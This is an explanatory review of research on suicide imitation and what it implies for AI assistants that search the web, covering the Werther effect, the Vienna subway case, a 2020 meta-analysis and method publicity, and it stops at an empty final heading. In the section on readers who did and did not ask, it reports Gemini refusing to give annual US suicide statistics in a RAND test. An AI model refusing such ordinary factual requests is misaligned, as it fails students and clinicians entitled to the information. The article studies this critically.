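# How AI Assistants That Search the Web Should Handle Suicide and Self-Harm Queries: The Evidence on Imitation

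## Suicide imitation, web search and AI answers: the background

Readers who are thinking about suicide or self-harm can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call 111 in the United Kingdom, or look up a crisis line for another country in the Find a Helpline directory.

An imitation effect is a rise in suicidal behaviour that results from exposure to another person's suicide or to a portrayal of one. Researchers also call it suicide contagion or the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel. A number of suicides across Europe followed the novel's publication. For most of its history the subject concerned novels, newspapers and television, but it now concerns software as well. A search-enabled assistant is an AI system that retrieves web pages and writes an answer from them. An AI summary, such as Google's AI Overview, is an answer of this kind shown above or in place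 of the search results. Microsoft Bing's *Keeping Trusted Content Visible in an AI-Powered Search World* describes the change as one in which the content a person sees first now matters more than what content exists.

Suicidal thoughts range from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts of killing oneself, with or without a plan. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act of self-injury with at least some intent to die. Non-suicidal self-injury lacks that intent; people often do it to relieve acute emotional pain. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies and clinicians, covers self-injury and suicide together because they often occur in the same people, and because past attempts and past self-injury are the most reliable signs of later risk. Saltz and Leibowicz add that a person can move towards crisis and back within one conversation.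 A self-harm query is any search or question about suicide or self-injury, whatever the reason for asking.

### Why one suicide might lead to another

The imitation hypothesis holds that some vulnerable people attempt suicide after learning of someone else's, and would not have done so otherwise. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted in 1897 that individuals may be open to suggestion, but he thought imitation too rare to change a society's suicide rate. According to *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, he therefore saw no use in forbidding newspapers to print suicide stories. The sociologist David Phillips reopened the question in the 1970s by comparing suicide counts before and after highly publicised deaths. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled later studies of the same general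 kind and estimated that suicides rose by about 13 per cent after news of a celebrity's suicide.

The word "contagion" has caused some confusion. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide Contagion*, reviewed 340 publications and found that a fifth used it to mean only a cluster of suicides close together in time or place. That usage is circular because it treats the closeness of the deaths as proof that one led to another. A badly run institution or an economic shock could produce the same cluster without any imitation. Cheng, Li and colleagues judged imitation the most useful sense of the term because researchers can test it.

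One of three recurring explanations for imitation is identification. Readers who see themselves in the person who died, through age, sex, ethnicity or similar troubles, may take that person's death as a model, and high social standing makes this more likely. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose more after the suicides of entertainers than after those of other celebrities, which fits this account, since the public feels it knows entertainers. Identification is also a reason not to give a single, simple cause for a death. If a report attributes a suicide to a break-up, readers going through one may identify with the person who died.

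Another explanation is that people learn a method. Method information, meaning content that tells a reader how a suicide was or could be carried out, makes that method come to mind more easily in someone already considering suicide. Deaths by the method in the news rise more steeply than suicides overall. But if this were the only explanation, people would just switch methods and the total number of suicides would stay flat, whereas the total also rises after celebrity suicides.

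The remaining explanation is normalisation, in which coverage makes suicide look like a common or acceptable response to difficulty. In the 1960s, the psychologist Wheeler described an early version, in which a person who is inclined to do something but holds back becomes less restrained after watching someone else do it without punishment. Carmichael and Whitley (2019), in *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States*, describe how the explanations may combine. An at-risk reader might feel an affinity with the person who died, conclude from sensational coverage that suicide is an acceptable or even heroic way out, and learn the practical details from the same article.

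National death counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Cheng and colleagues list the psychological mechanism among the open questions. The distinction is still useful to someone designing an assistant, because each explanation concerns a different part of a text (the biography, the practical detail or the tone). Imitation can also be protective. Coping stories describe people who had suicidal thoughts and got through them, and researchers call the protective influence of these stories the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is reminded of the alternatives to suicide in time. *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for journalists from the World Health Organization (WHO), calls for more such stories. It is the best-known set of safe messaging guidelines, which advise on how to write about suicide without encouraging imitation.

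### One query through an assistant

Suppose a singer's suicide is in the morning's news, and someone types the singer's name and "suicide" into an assistant that searches the web. The assistant's designer can filter the results by dropping a source, frame the content by choosing its order and wording, or withhold content by leaving some of it out or giving no answer from it. Products differ in detail, but Microsoft (2026) has published a fairly full account of the steps its consumer assistant, Copilot, follows.

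**Classifying the query.** Copilot runs the prompt, the conversation so far and the company's standing instructions through several classifiers, which are machine-learning models that sort text into categories. Search engines have used a cruder method. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, understood that Google and Bing used a fixed list of terms. Designers can have a system withhold an answer at this stage. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, who compared company policies in February 2026, Google's Gemini redirects to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation when it rates a prompt as very likely to concern self-harm, while a classifier in Anthropic's Claude triggers a crisis banner. The singer query is hard for all of these systems to classify because it contains the word "suicide" but almost no information about the person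 asking.

**Deciding whether to search.** A model can answer some questions from what it learned in training, but it needs to search for others, such as a question about a death in that morning's news. When it doesn't search, it has no sources to filter, so it can only choose how to frame the answer and what to withhold.

To retrieve information, the assistant writes its own search query. Microsoft says that the workplace version of Copilot identifies the terms on which web information would improve the answer, then sends Bing a query based on them. Designers rarely discuss this step as a safety measure, but it could be one. For example, the assistant could search for the singer's life and work and leave out the manner of death.

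Bing orders pages partly by a score for quality and credibility. Microsoft says the factors include the reputation of the sites that link to a page and whether the page exists solely to cause harm. This score lowers the ranking of a page that encourages suicide. It has much less effect on a respected newspaper's detailed description of the singer's death, because the article is relevant and its source is reputable. Ranking matters more in Copilot than in ordinary search because Copilot builds its summary from the top results, whereas a person using ordinary search can scroll past the first result.

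Filtering proper happens when an assistant drops sources. Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants checks whether each result is relevant to the question, and Microsoft's *Use public websites to improve generative answers* mentions ready-made guardrails for self-harm content. It is difficult to define a bad page. When Cheng and Yom-Tov had coders sort search results, they needed separate labels for pages that discouraged suicide, promoted it, did both or were neutral. A filter that keeps or drops whole pages must either lose the useful part of a mixed page or let the harmful part through.

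When an assistant writes its answer, framing and withholding matter most, and a summary can undo a careful journalist's work. WHO advises leaving the method out. If an editor insists on including it, WHO recommends mentioning it once, in general terms, in the middle of the story and never in the headline or the opening. A model asked how a singer died will tend to put that detail in its first sentence. It may also cut the crisis line, which many articles print at the end. Copilot links to its sources, so readers can still click through to a detail that the answer withholds.

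A helpline notice is the box of crisis contacts that a search engine or assistant shows for some queries. Bing places its notices at the top of the results page and adapts them to the country. WHO advises journalists to list a few good services, check the numbers regularly, and avoid long lists, which can overwhelm readers. This advice applies to helpline notices with little change. A notice appears only if a classifier first flags the query, and it doesn't change the text beneath it.

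Microsoft concedes that its safeguards will sometimes fail, because the models behind them are probabilistic. Saltz and Leibowicz report OpenAI's finding that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, which is a good reason not to rely on the first classifier alone.

### Readers who did not ask and searchers who did

Most of the research on imitation concerns newspapers and television. A front-page story reaches people who never asked for it. This unsought exposure happens to a large part of a population within a day or so, which is why researchers can look for its effect in national death counts. Exposure through a web search is sought, happens to one person at a time, and depends on what that person had in mind.

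Because the user asks for it, an AI answer could be more dangerous than an article, or less. Someone in crisis who looks for method information is probably closer to acting than the average newspaper reader, and would get the detail just when they want it. But that person is already thinking about suicide, so an answer is less likely to introduce the idea, and the assistant can offer help immediately. Cause and effect are also harder to separate when people seek out the material. If people who read a lot about suicide online later attempt it more often, their state of mind before the search may explain both the reading and the attempts.

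Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues left studies of online searching out of their analysis because those studies did not distinguish people looking for help from people looking for sites that promote suicide. WHO says findings from traditional media can inform prevention online, but it calls the research on online depictions very limited and notes signs of both harm and protection. The advice on content seems to carry over better than the numbers do. Leaving out a method is sensible however the reader reached the page, but nobody can apply the 13 per cent figure from celebrity news to an AI summary.

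A student writing an essay, a clinician, a bereaved sister and a man in crisis may all type the same words into a search. These groups can also overlap. WHO counts the bereaved among those most vulnerable to imitation, and suicidal thoughts are common. A US survey cited by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated that 9.4 million adults, 4 per cent of the population, had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. Clinicians predict suicide poorly even when they can question a patient face to face. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

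An assistant working from a line of text will do no better, so its designer has to write for all of these readers at once. Refusing everyone is a poor solution because it fails the student and the clinician. In a RAND test, for example, Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year. Saltz and Leibowicz also argue that breaking off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself do harm.

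### What each kind of study can show

**Before-and-after population studies** compare the number of suicides before and after a publicised death. The better ones, known as interrupted time series, use a long run of earlier counts to estimate how many deaths to expect, allowing for season and trend. Their great strength is that they measure deaths, but they cannot show whether the people who died had seen the coverage, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues state that such designs cannot test causality. WHO makes the stronger claim that the excess deaths would not have occurred without the reporting, because deaths merely brought forward would be followed by a matching dip, and no dip appears. The missing dip rules out that alternative, but it does not separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the news itself, which would have spread by word of mouth anyway. The two sources are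 not independent, since Niederkrotenthaler also co-led the writing of the WHO guide.

**Randomised trials** assign people by chance to see different material, such as a coping story or an unrelated text, and compare them afterwards. Random assignment keeps people's prior state of mind from biasing the comparison. Suicide is too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size, so trials use weaker outcomes, such as suicidal thoughts or the intention to seek help. No ethics board would let researchers give method information to people at risk.

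**Search logs** record what people typed, what the search engine showed them and what they clicked. Cheng and Yom-Tov used ten months of Bing searches from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Logs cover more people than any trial could recruit, all searching for their own reasons, but they don't record what those people do offline. When someone stops searching about suicide, they may have phoned a helpline, found what they wanted or made an attempt, and the log looks the same in each case.

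In **audits**, researchers submit prepared queries to a search engine or assistant and grade the results. This is the most direct way to learn how a product responds to a self-harm query, and outsiders can do it without the company's data. Audits don't measure how the answers affect readers. They also tend to use single questions, which chatbots handle best, and their findings can become outdated quickly because the company may have changed the product by the time a paper appears.

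## Vienna's subway and the study of suicide news

Vienna opened the first parts of its subway in 1978. Suicides there began to rise steeply in 1984, and the newspapers covered them dramatically. A working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention drew up guidelines for journalists and launched them in mid-1987 with a press campaign. The subway had 19 suicides and suicide attempts in the first half of that year and three in the second half. People who write guidelines have relied on the case ever since. The European Alliance Against Depression (EAAD, 2022) presents it to journalists as a positive example.

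The Viennese guidelines asked for short reports or none. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) describes an agreement with the media to abstain from reporting on suicides, and in 1988 the press carried no reports of subway suicides. So the evidence from Vienna is about near-silence more than careful wording. An assistant that leaves a suicide out of a morning news digest does roughly what the Viennese editors did, but answering a direct question in careful language was not tested there.

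Estimates of the fall in subway suicides differ because some include attempts. Belur, Sherry and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, report that suicides fell by 84 per cent, from 19 to three, but Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013), in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, show that those totals include attempts. Sonneck and colleagues report that suicides alone fell by 75 per cent and that the fall lasted for five years. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, followed the subway until 1996 and found that the numbers were still rather low.

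### What a study without a control city can show

The researchers could not compare Vienna with a city that had a similar subway and whose press coverage had not changed. Cox and colleagues rank before-and-after studies like this one below studies with a comparison site, and rank both below randomised trials. They call the evidence for press guidelines promising but weaker than the evidence for physical barriers.

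Chance alone is a poor explanation for the drop. If the underlying rate had been the same in both halves of 1987 and the events had been independent, a split as uneven as 19 to three would occur less than one time in a thousand. But the Association stepped in because the numbers were unusually high, and unusually high numbers tend to fall even without intervention. If suicides do prompt one another, the events aren't independent either, and a cluster may end on its own. Toronto's subway had a cluster in 1971. The researcher Littmann, who studied the years 1966 to 1977, found that the city's main newspaper ran suicide stories just as often after a subway suicide as before one, in both cluster and ordinary years.

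Other things may also have changed, such as the size of the subway network. The review *The socio-environmental determinants of railway suicide* cites a finding that subway suicides increased when more stations were open during a period of heavy coverage. A growing network could explain part of a rise in suicides, but it is unlikely to explain a sudden fall.

Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck re-examined the case in 2007 using an interrupted time series of national suicide figures going back to 1946. After the guidelines, Austria had about 81 fewer suicides a year than the model predicted (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 149). They also compared three areas of the country, divided by how widely people read the cooperating newspapers, which is the best substitute for a control city. Most of the reduction came from the area where those papers had the most readers. A cluster ending on its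 own on one city's subway would not produce that pattern. The national fall also counts against the worry that people had only died by suicide elsewhere instead.

That interval is wide, though, and Austria's overall suicide rate also began a long decline in 1987 after rising slowly, a change that may have had several causes. In *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*, Sonneck had earlier surveyed every suicide report in the country's two largest dailies. He concluded that any influence of the press was substantial only for particular methods, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect on the national total.

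Researchers have also used newspaper strikes to test whether suicides fall when coverage stops. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto examined seven American cities whose papers had stopped printing for between 25 and 135 days, and found no effect on suicides. In Detroit, where the stoppage lasted 268 days, the suicide rate fell among women, especially those under 35. A later study of a New York strike also found a fall only among younger women. More recently, researchers ran a campaign with 22 newsrooms to improve their reporting on suicide. The reporting improved, and there was tentative evidence of fewer suicides.

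This evidence makes it likely that news coverage contributed to the suicides on Vienna's subway, but it does not support the common claim that reporting guidelines cut suicides by 80 per cent.

### Phillips and the front page

*The influence of suggestion on suicide* (Phillips, 1974) is the source of the method behind most of this research and of the term "Werther effect". Phillips listed the suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967. For each one, he compared the number of suicides in the United States that month, or the following month if the story ran after the 23rd, with the average for the same calendar month in the years before and after. Using the same month removes seasonal effects, and averaging the years on either side removes any steady trend.

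In November 1965, for example, 1,710 Americans died by suicide. The figures for the Novembers on either side were 1,639 and 1,665, which average 1,652, so the excess was 58. Phillips found an excess after 26 stories and a shortfall after seven. If the stories had made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about seven times in 10,000.

He also checked whether more publicity was associated with more deaths. Stories that never reached the front page of the *New York Daily News*, the country's most popular daily, were followed by an average of 25 excess suicides. Stories that stayed on the front page for three days were followed by about 83, and the single story that stayed for four days was followed by almost 200. The excess grew with time on the front page, but the three-day and four-day figures come from only three stories in total.

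Phillips tested other explanations for the increase in suicides. If grief were responsible, the deaths of presidents should have had an even larger effect, yet suicides rose after five such deaths and fell after three. If worsening conditions in society had caused both the famous suicide and the others, the increase should have begun before the story appeared, but it did not. Phillips found no dip in suicides in the months that followed, though he allowed that the stories might have hastened some deaths by a longer period. The same reservation applies to WHO's argument, which also relies on the absence of a dip.

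Later researchers disputed the statistics, as Pirkis, Blood and colleagues (2018) describe in *Suicide and the news and information media*. Wasserman extended the data to 1977, allowed for unemployment and war, and found no overall effect of front-page stories, only an effect of celebrity suicides. Stack then showed that Wasserman had missed about three quarters of the celebrity stories. With a fuller list, the effect appeared for entertainers and politicians, and Stack's later work found a smaller one for people who were not famous. Hittner reanalysed the data in 2005, correcting for the correlation between expected and observed counts, and reported "only partial support" for the Werther effect. Pirkis and colleagues summarise his result more strongly, as no association between heavier publicity and more suicides.

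A German study by Jonas helps show how far Phillips's original method might mislead. Jonas had daily figures from the state of Baden-Württemberg, so he could tell whether a death came before or after a story, which Phillips could not do with monthly figures. He analysed the data using both Phillips's method and a stricter time-series regression. Suicides rose after stories about prominent people in both analyses, but the rise was larger with Phillips's method.

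### The 2020 meta-analysis

By 2020 there were more than 150 studies of media reports and suicide, of very uneven quality. For their meta-analysis, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues included only those that compared suicide deaths before and after non-fictional media reports, with a follow-up of no more than two months. They excluded studies confined to one subgroup, such as teenagers, because researchers might have chosen the subgroup that showed an effect. They also excluded studies of newly emerging methods, which the next section covers. When several papers covered the same celebrity in the same place, they kept only one.

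Their search returned 8,823 references. After removing duplicates and screening abstracts, they read 143 papers in full and kept 31. Eleven of the 31, including Phillips's 1974 study, had a serious risk of bias, so the main results come from the other 20.

| What the media reported | What researchers counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 83.5% |
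| A celebrity's suicide and its method | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 72.1% |
| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 0.02% |

A rate ratio of 1.13 means 13 per cent more suicides than expected, over a period that was typically 28 days. I² estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, and statisticians call values around 75 per cent high. The 13 per cent is therefore an average of quite different effects. The increase was 17 per cent in studies of entertainers and 8 per cent in studies of other celebrities. The analysts could not fully separate fame from study design, because the studies of a single celebrity were mostly studies of entertainers. Some of the "celebrities" were regional politicians whom most of the public would not have known, so the average may understate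 the effect of a very famous person's death.

There are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. When researchers plot each study's result against its precision, the points should scatter evenly around the average. In the plot for celebrity suicides, studies with small or null results seemed to be missing, possibly because journals never published them. Three of the 14 studies were about the same death, Robin Williams's, and the estimate fell to 10 per cent when the analysts kept only the best of the three. It also fell to 10 per cent when they added the studies at serious risk of bias. A fair estimate for a well-known person seems to be between 5 and 20 per cent.

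The result for general reporting is the effect of one extra article, usually measured on the following day, not the effect of all news about suicide. If the effects multiplied, 50 extra articles would give a rise of about 10 per cent, with an interval from a 14 per cent fall to a 49 per cent rise. The five studies also used broad search terms that grouped harmful stories with helpful ones. Their results neither justify an assistant filtering out every page that mentions suicide nor show that all such pages are safe.

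### What 13 per cent means in deaths

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues could not calculate absolute numbers because most of the studies did not report how common suicide was beforehand. An assumed rate gives an idea of the scale. A country of 10 million people in which 12 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year would have 1,200 suicides a year.

Expected deaths in 28 days = 10,000,000 × (12 ÷ 100,000) × (28 ÷ 365) ≈ 92

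Extra deaths = 92 × 0.13 ≈ 12

The confidence interval of 8 to 18 per cent gives seven to 17 extra deaths, and the lower estimate of 10 per cent gives nine. A monthly count of this size varies by about 10 either way by chance, so researchers could barely detect the effect of one celebrity's death in a single country of 10 million. In a country of 330 million with the same rate, the expected number is about 3,040 and the extra deaths about 395, while chance variation is around 55. Researchers therefore rely on large countries and pooled studies, and a null result from one country proves little.

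The same example shows how much of the rise might come from learning a method. Suppose a quarter of the 92 people, or 23, would have died by the method in the news. A 30 per cent increase would add about seven deaths by that method, so about five of the 12 extra deaths would be by other methods. This split is rough because the two percentages come from overlapping but different sets of studies. Still, an assistant that only withheld the method would probably leave part of the imitation effect in place.

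### The death or the coverage?

The meta-analysis compares periods with and without a reported celebrity suicide, so it cannot separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the death itself. None of its 31 studies was rated at low risk of confounding.

Pirkis and colleagues reviewed 56 studies of newspapers and consider it reasonable to call the association causal, which goes further than Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues do. The two groups share an author, Jane Pirkis, and differ mostly in the standards they apply. The 2018 newspaper review uses a checklist from epidemiology, whose criteria include whether the association recurs across places and methods, whether it grows with exposure, whether the deaths follow the reports, and whether a causal link makes sense. The newspaper research does well on these criteria, but its evidence is weakest on whether the people who died had seen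 the reports.

Coroners' records fill a little of that gap. After a popular television reporter died in Quebec in 1999, researchers went through 79 records from the following weeks and found direct evidence of his influence in ten. After a Hong Kong singer's death in 2003, 13 suicide notes or police files mentioned him. These records show that some people had the celebrity's death in mind, but not that a news report, rather than the loss itself, was the deciding factor.

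Comparing places with different coverage tests the effect of coverage more directly. *A Dose-Response Relationship Between Imitational Suicides and Newspaper Distribution*, by Etzersdorfer, Voracek and Sonneck, examined the suicide of an Austrian celebrity that the country's largest newspaper had covered heavily. Suicides by the reported method rose most in the regions where the newspaper had the most readers, and its distribution explained 40 per cent of the variation in the changes. Kurt Cobain's death in 1994 allows a cruder comparison. Suicides did not rise around Seattle, his home city, where coverage largely kept to what guidelines now advise, but they did rise in France, where coverage did not follow that advice. Seattle and France differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but if grief alone were responsible, one would expect a larger rise in Seattle.

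The separation matters because an assistant can influence the coverage but cannot keep the death from a user who has just typed the celebrity's name. The Quebec researchers also found that calls to five suicide prevention centres tripled in the four days after the reporter's death. A surge of searches about a celebrity's suicide will therefore include many from people looking for help.

### Which features of an article matter

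If coverage itself has an effect, designers need to know which parts of it cause harm. Some studies look at who the story is about. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2009), in *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide*, examined 179 people whose suicides Austria's largest newspapers had reported by name. Celebrity was the only characteristic that predicted a rise in suicides overall. Suicides by the same method among people of similar age and sex to the person reported were also more likely to rise if that person was aged 30 to 64, and less likely to rise if they were a suspected criminal. The finding about suspected criminals fits the idea that readers imitate people they identify with, since few readers want to identify with a suspect.

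Other studies examine the text of the reports. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues coded 497 Austrian press items from the first half of 2005 and compared suicides in the week after each item with those in an earlier week. Suicides tended to rise after repeated reports of the same death, talk of an epidemic, and items that passed on myths about suicide. They tended to fall after stories about coping, and later trials have followed up this finding. Suicides also rose after articles mainly about suicide research, which is hard to explain as imitation. Perhaps newspapers turn to researchers when suicides are already in the news. The study also tested so many features that some links will have appeared by chance.

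In Toronto in 2018, Sinyor and colleagues similarly linked the content of press reports to suicide deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite this work as finding that suicides are particularly likely to increase after reports that present suicide as inevitable. An AI summary could easily introduce this fault. A model asked why someone died may take a divorce, a debt and an illness from three separate articles and present them as a chain leading to the death, although none of the articles did so.

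The effects of the number of stories and their content are difficult to separate. Gould, Kleinman and colleagues compared 48 clusters of suicides among American teenagers and young adults with places where one young person had died by suicide and no cluster followed. In the cluster communities, newspapers had run more stories after the first death, put more of them on the front page, and more often used the word "suicide" in headlines or described the method. After the researchers adjusted for the number of stories, only a sad picture and the celebrity of the person who had died still distinguished the coverage in cluster communities. A study of a cluster in South Wales in 2008 found no clear relationship between newspaper reports and deaths, though a single cluster is too small to rule out a relationship.

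Stack (2005), in *Suicide in the media*, analysed 419 findings from 55 studies. Findings about stories that stressed negative definitions of suicide were 99 per cent less likely to show a copycat effect. Taken literally, this would favour disapproving coverage, but such coverage could also shame bereaved families and people who need help. The analysis is weak evidence for accepting that risk, because it recorded only whether each finding showed an increase and did not account for the quality of the studies.

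### The guidelines, item by item

WHO's guide and national guides, such as those of the Samaritans, the British crisis-line charity, belong to the same tradition of advice. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* groups these kinds of recommendations under method, location, identification and prominence. Most guidelines also recommend including sources of help and a message of hope. The research supports some of these recommendations much better than others.

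| Advice | What the research shows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method | Deaths by a celebrity's reported method rise by 30 per cent, against 13 per cent for all suicides | Evidence from population studies |
| Avoid prominence and repetition | Heavier coverage precedes larger rises in several countries | Evidence from population studies |
| Tell coping stories | Suicides tended to fall after such items in Austria; trials have tested them since | Evidence, including trials |
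| Don't present suicide as inevitable or an epidemic | Rises followed such reports in Toronto and Austria | Some evidence |
| Leave out the location | Vienna's press stopped reporting the deaths altogether, so the location had no separate test | Mostly expert judgement |
| Don't glorify the person | Fame predicts rises, but studies rarely separate fame from tone | Mostly expert judgement |
| Don't give a single cause | The advice fits the findings on identification | Mostly expert judgement |
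| Print sources of help | Adding them to an article made little difference to students | Expert judgement |

The last row comes from Williams and Witte, who in 2017 gave 296 American college students one of three articles: a report of a suicide, the same report with prevention resources and educational material, or a story on another subject. They found almost no differences in mood, attitudes to seeking help or knowledge of warning signs. Anestis, Bryan and colleagues had earlier compared an article that broke the guidelines with a corrected version and found no difference in suicide risk. Both experiments used students, few of whom were likely to be in crisis, and reading a single article is much less exposure than seeing a week of headlines. Still, these results leave the case for guidelines resting almost entirely on population studies. The reason to include a crisis number is that a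 reader who needs one may use it, whether or not it changes the average student's attitudes.

The effect of reporting guidelines may also depend on how many an article follows. Hagihara and colleagues scored Japanese newspaper articles from 2008 against seven reporting recommendations. Only articles that broke five or more were associated with later suicide attempts. An assistant that combines several sources can break five even if no single source does, by taking the method from one page, the location from another and a photograph from a third. Its designer would have to check the finished answer as well as its sources.

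## Publishing a method: a book, a television drama and a new method in East Asia

After a celebrity's suicide, deaths by the reported method rise by about 30 per cent, but a news story reports both a death and a method. A best-selling instruction book for people with terminal illnesses, published in the United States in 1991, partly separates the two because it recommended methods without news of a death.

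Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) examined suicides in New York City in the year after publication. Deaths by one of the recommended methods increased substantially, while deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly. Marzuk and colleagues (1994) then compared national figures for 1990 and 1991. Deaths by one recommended method rose by 31 per cent, from 334 to 437, and deaths by the other rose by 5 per cent, from 3,143 to 3,314. The national total did not change.

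These figures cannot show whether people merely switched methods. The two increases add up to 274 deaths, and the country had about 31,000 suicides a year. The difference between two annual totals of that size varies by around 250 through chance, so the total could have looked much the same whether all 274 people had switched or none had. The larger percentage increase is well beyond chance, so something changed how people died. The book is the obvious candidate, although comparing two years cannot prove it.

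### The hospital drama

Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (1999) knew in advance that an episode of a popular British hospital drama would show a serious case of self-poisoning, so they could plan their study before the broadcast in November 1996. Most earlier researchers had worked backwards from old records. Forty-nine hospitals counted self-poisoning patients in the three weeks before the episode and the three weeks after. Clinicians at 25 services also asked patients what they had watched, and completed 1,047 questionnaires.

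Attendances rose by 17 per cent in the first week (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 28) and by 9 per cent in the second (0 to 19), then returned to their earlier level. Deaths involving the substance shown did not rise, but there were only 34 before the broadcast and 26 after, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Thirty-two of the patients interviewed in the first week had seen the episode. A fifth of them said it had influenced their decision, and 17 per cent said it had influenced their choice of substance, which is about half a dozen people in each case. The comparison between viewers before and after the broadcast is stronger evidence. Use of the substance shown doubled among viewers and changed little among non-viewers.

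The evidence that the drama increased the number of attempts is weaker. Before the broadcast, 16 per cent of patients had watched the previous week's episode. If viewers had accounted for the whole 17 per cent increase in attempts, their share of patients should have risen to about 28 per cent, but it rose only to 18 per cent. Much of the increase may therefore have had another cause, although some patients may have heard about the story from others, and clinicians completed questionnaires for only about half the patients. Earlier British research on television fiction was also inconsistent. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* lists two studies that found an effect, two that found none and two with mixed results. Correspondents including Veysey and Kamanyire questioned the design and conclusions of the 1999 study, and Hawton and colleagues replied with further evidence.

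The script had emphasised how dangerous the substance was. Some patients said they had avoided it for that reason, but most of those who said the drama had influenced their choice were swayed towards using it. Because a warning may inform some people as well as deter others, an assistant cannot make method information safe by adding one.

### A new method in Hong Kong and Taiwan

In November 1998, Hong Kong newspapers reported in detail a woman's suicide by a method that had been very rare. Within about five years, that method was the second most common in both Hong Kong and Taiwan, whose people share a written language and could read the same reports. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) dated the start of the increase to 1999 in Hong Kong, 2001 in Taiwan, 2003 in Japan and 2008 in South Korea.

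Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013) compared daily deaths in Taiwan from 1998 to 2002 with reports in two of its three main newspapers. Each article about the new method was followed by 16 per cent more deaths by that method the next day (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 26). Articles about other methods had no such association. Deaths also influenced coverage, since each death by the new method was followed by 31 per cent more reporting of it. But coverage peaked in February 2002, four months before deaths did, which is some evidence that the articles contributed. In a separate interview study that Chen and colleagues cite, 87 per cent of survivors of attempts by this method said media reports had contributed to their choice.

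A likely explanation is that readers learn little from an article about a familiar method, while an article about an unfamiliar one gives them a new option. Deaths by the new method stayed high after the Taiwanese newspapers reduced their coverage. By then the method was common knowledge, and less coverage could not change that. Withholding information about a method is therefore likely to matter most when few people know about it.

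Cheng, Chen and Yip (2017), in *Media effects on suicide methods*, found something different in Hong Kong. They modelled 6,958 suicides and 6,308 newspaper articles from 1998 to 2005. They estimated that each article about the new method led to an average of 0.56 further deaths by it, and that each article about another suicide led to an average of 0.50 deaths by other methods. If both figures were right, newspaper articles would account for nearly half of all suicides in Hong Kong in those years. That is hard to believe given the much smaller effects in the celebrity studies. Deaths and articles cluster for many of the same reasons, and the model probably did not fully separate the effect of the articles from those shared causes.

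### Added deaths or replaced ones?

Substitution means that people who would have used one method use another instead, so a new method need not add to the total number of suicides. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) compared Taiwan with two earlier periods when a new method spread through England and Wales. The table gives the change in annual deaths per 100,000 people aged 15 and over.

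| Place and period | New method | All other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1919–1935 | +5.1 | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| England and Wales, 1975–1992, men | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| England and Wales, 1975–1992, women | +0.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | +7.3 | +2.1 | +9.4 |

In the earliest period, deaths by other methods fell by less than half as much as deaths by the new method rose, which is consistent with partial substitution. But such a fall can also have other causes. Among women from 1975 to 1992, deaths by other methods fell by nearly ten times as much as deaths by the new method rose, so most of that fall must have had another cause.

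Taiwan's suicide rate had been rising since about 1992, and the rise did not speed up when the new method appeared, so it is unclear whether the method added deaths. It may have caused extra deaths at a time when the rate would otherwise have levelled off. Or the rate might have kept rising anyway, with people switching to the new method. Thomas and colleagues consider switching less likely to be the main explanation, because the rise in deaths by other methods had already slowed in 1997, two years before the new method took hold. For men, though, the confidence interval for the date of that slowdown runs from 1995 to 2005, so the order of events is uncertain.

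Hong Kong provides better evidence that the method added deaths. Chang and colleagues found that the overall suicide rate rose from 1998 to 2003 as the new method spread, while the rate for all other methods fell gradually. Liu and colleagues (2007) found that overall rates in Hong Kong and urban Taiwan were more than 20 per cent higher in 2002 than in 1997, with no matching fall in older methods. A 2002 Hong Kong study found no change in the overall rate, but its data ended in 1999, when the method had only begun to spread. Hong Kong also had a long property slump in these years. Cheng, Chen and Yip linked lower property prices to more suicides, so the new method was probably not responsible for the whole increase.

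The pattern varied elsewhere. Among Japanese men, deaths by other methods fell as the new one spread, which suggests substitution, but the overall suicide rate among Japanese women rose. In South Korea and Singapore, the spread of the method was not linked to the overall rate. Chang and colleagues counted nearly 50,000 more deaths by the method across the five places by 2011 than if it had stayed at its earlier level. Not all of these were additional suicides, because some of those people would have died by other methods. About two thirds of the deaths were in Japan, where the official category also included another method that became common in 2008.

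### Why substitution is often incomplete

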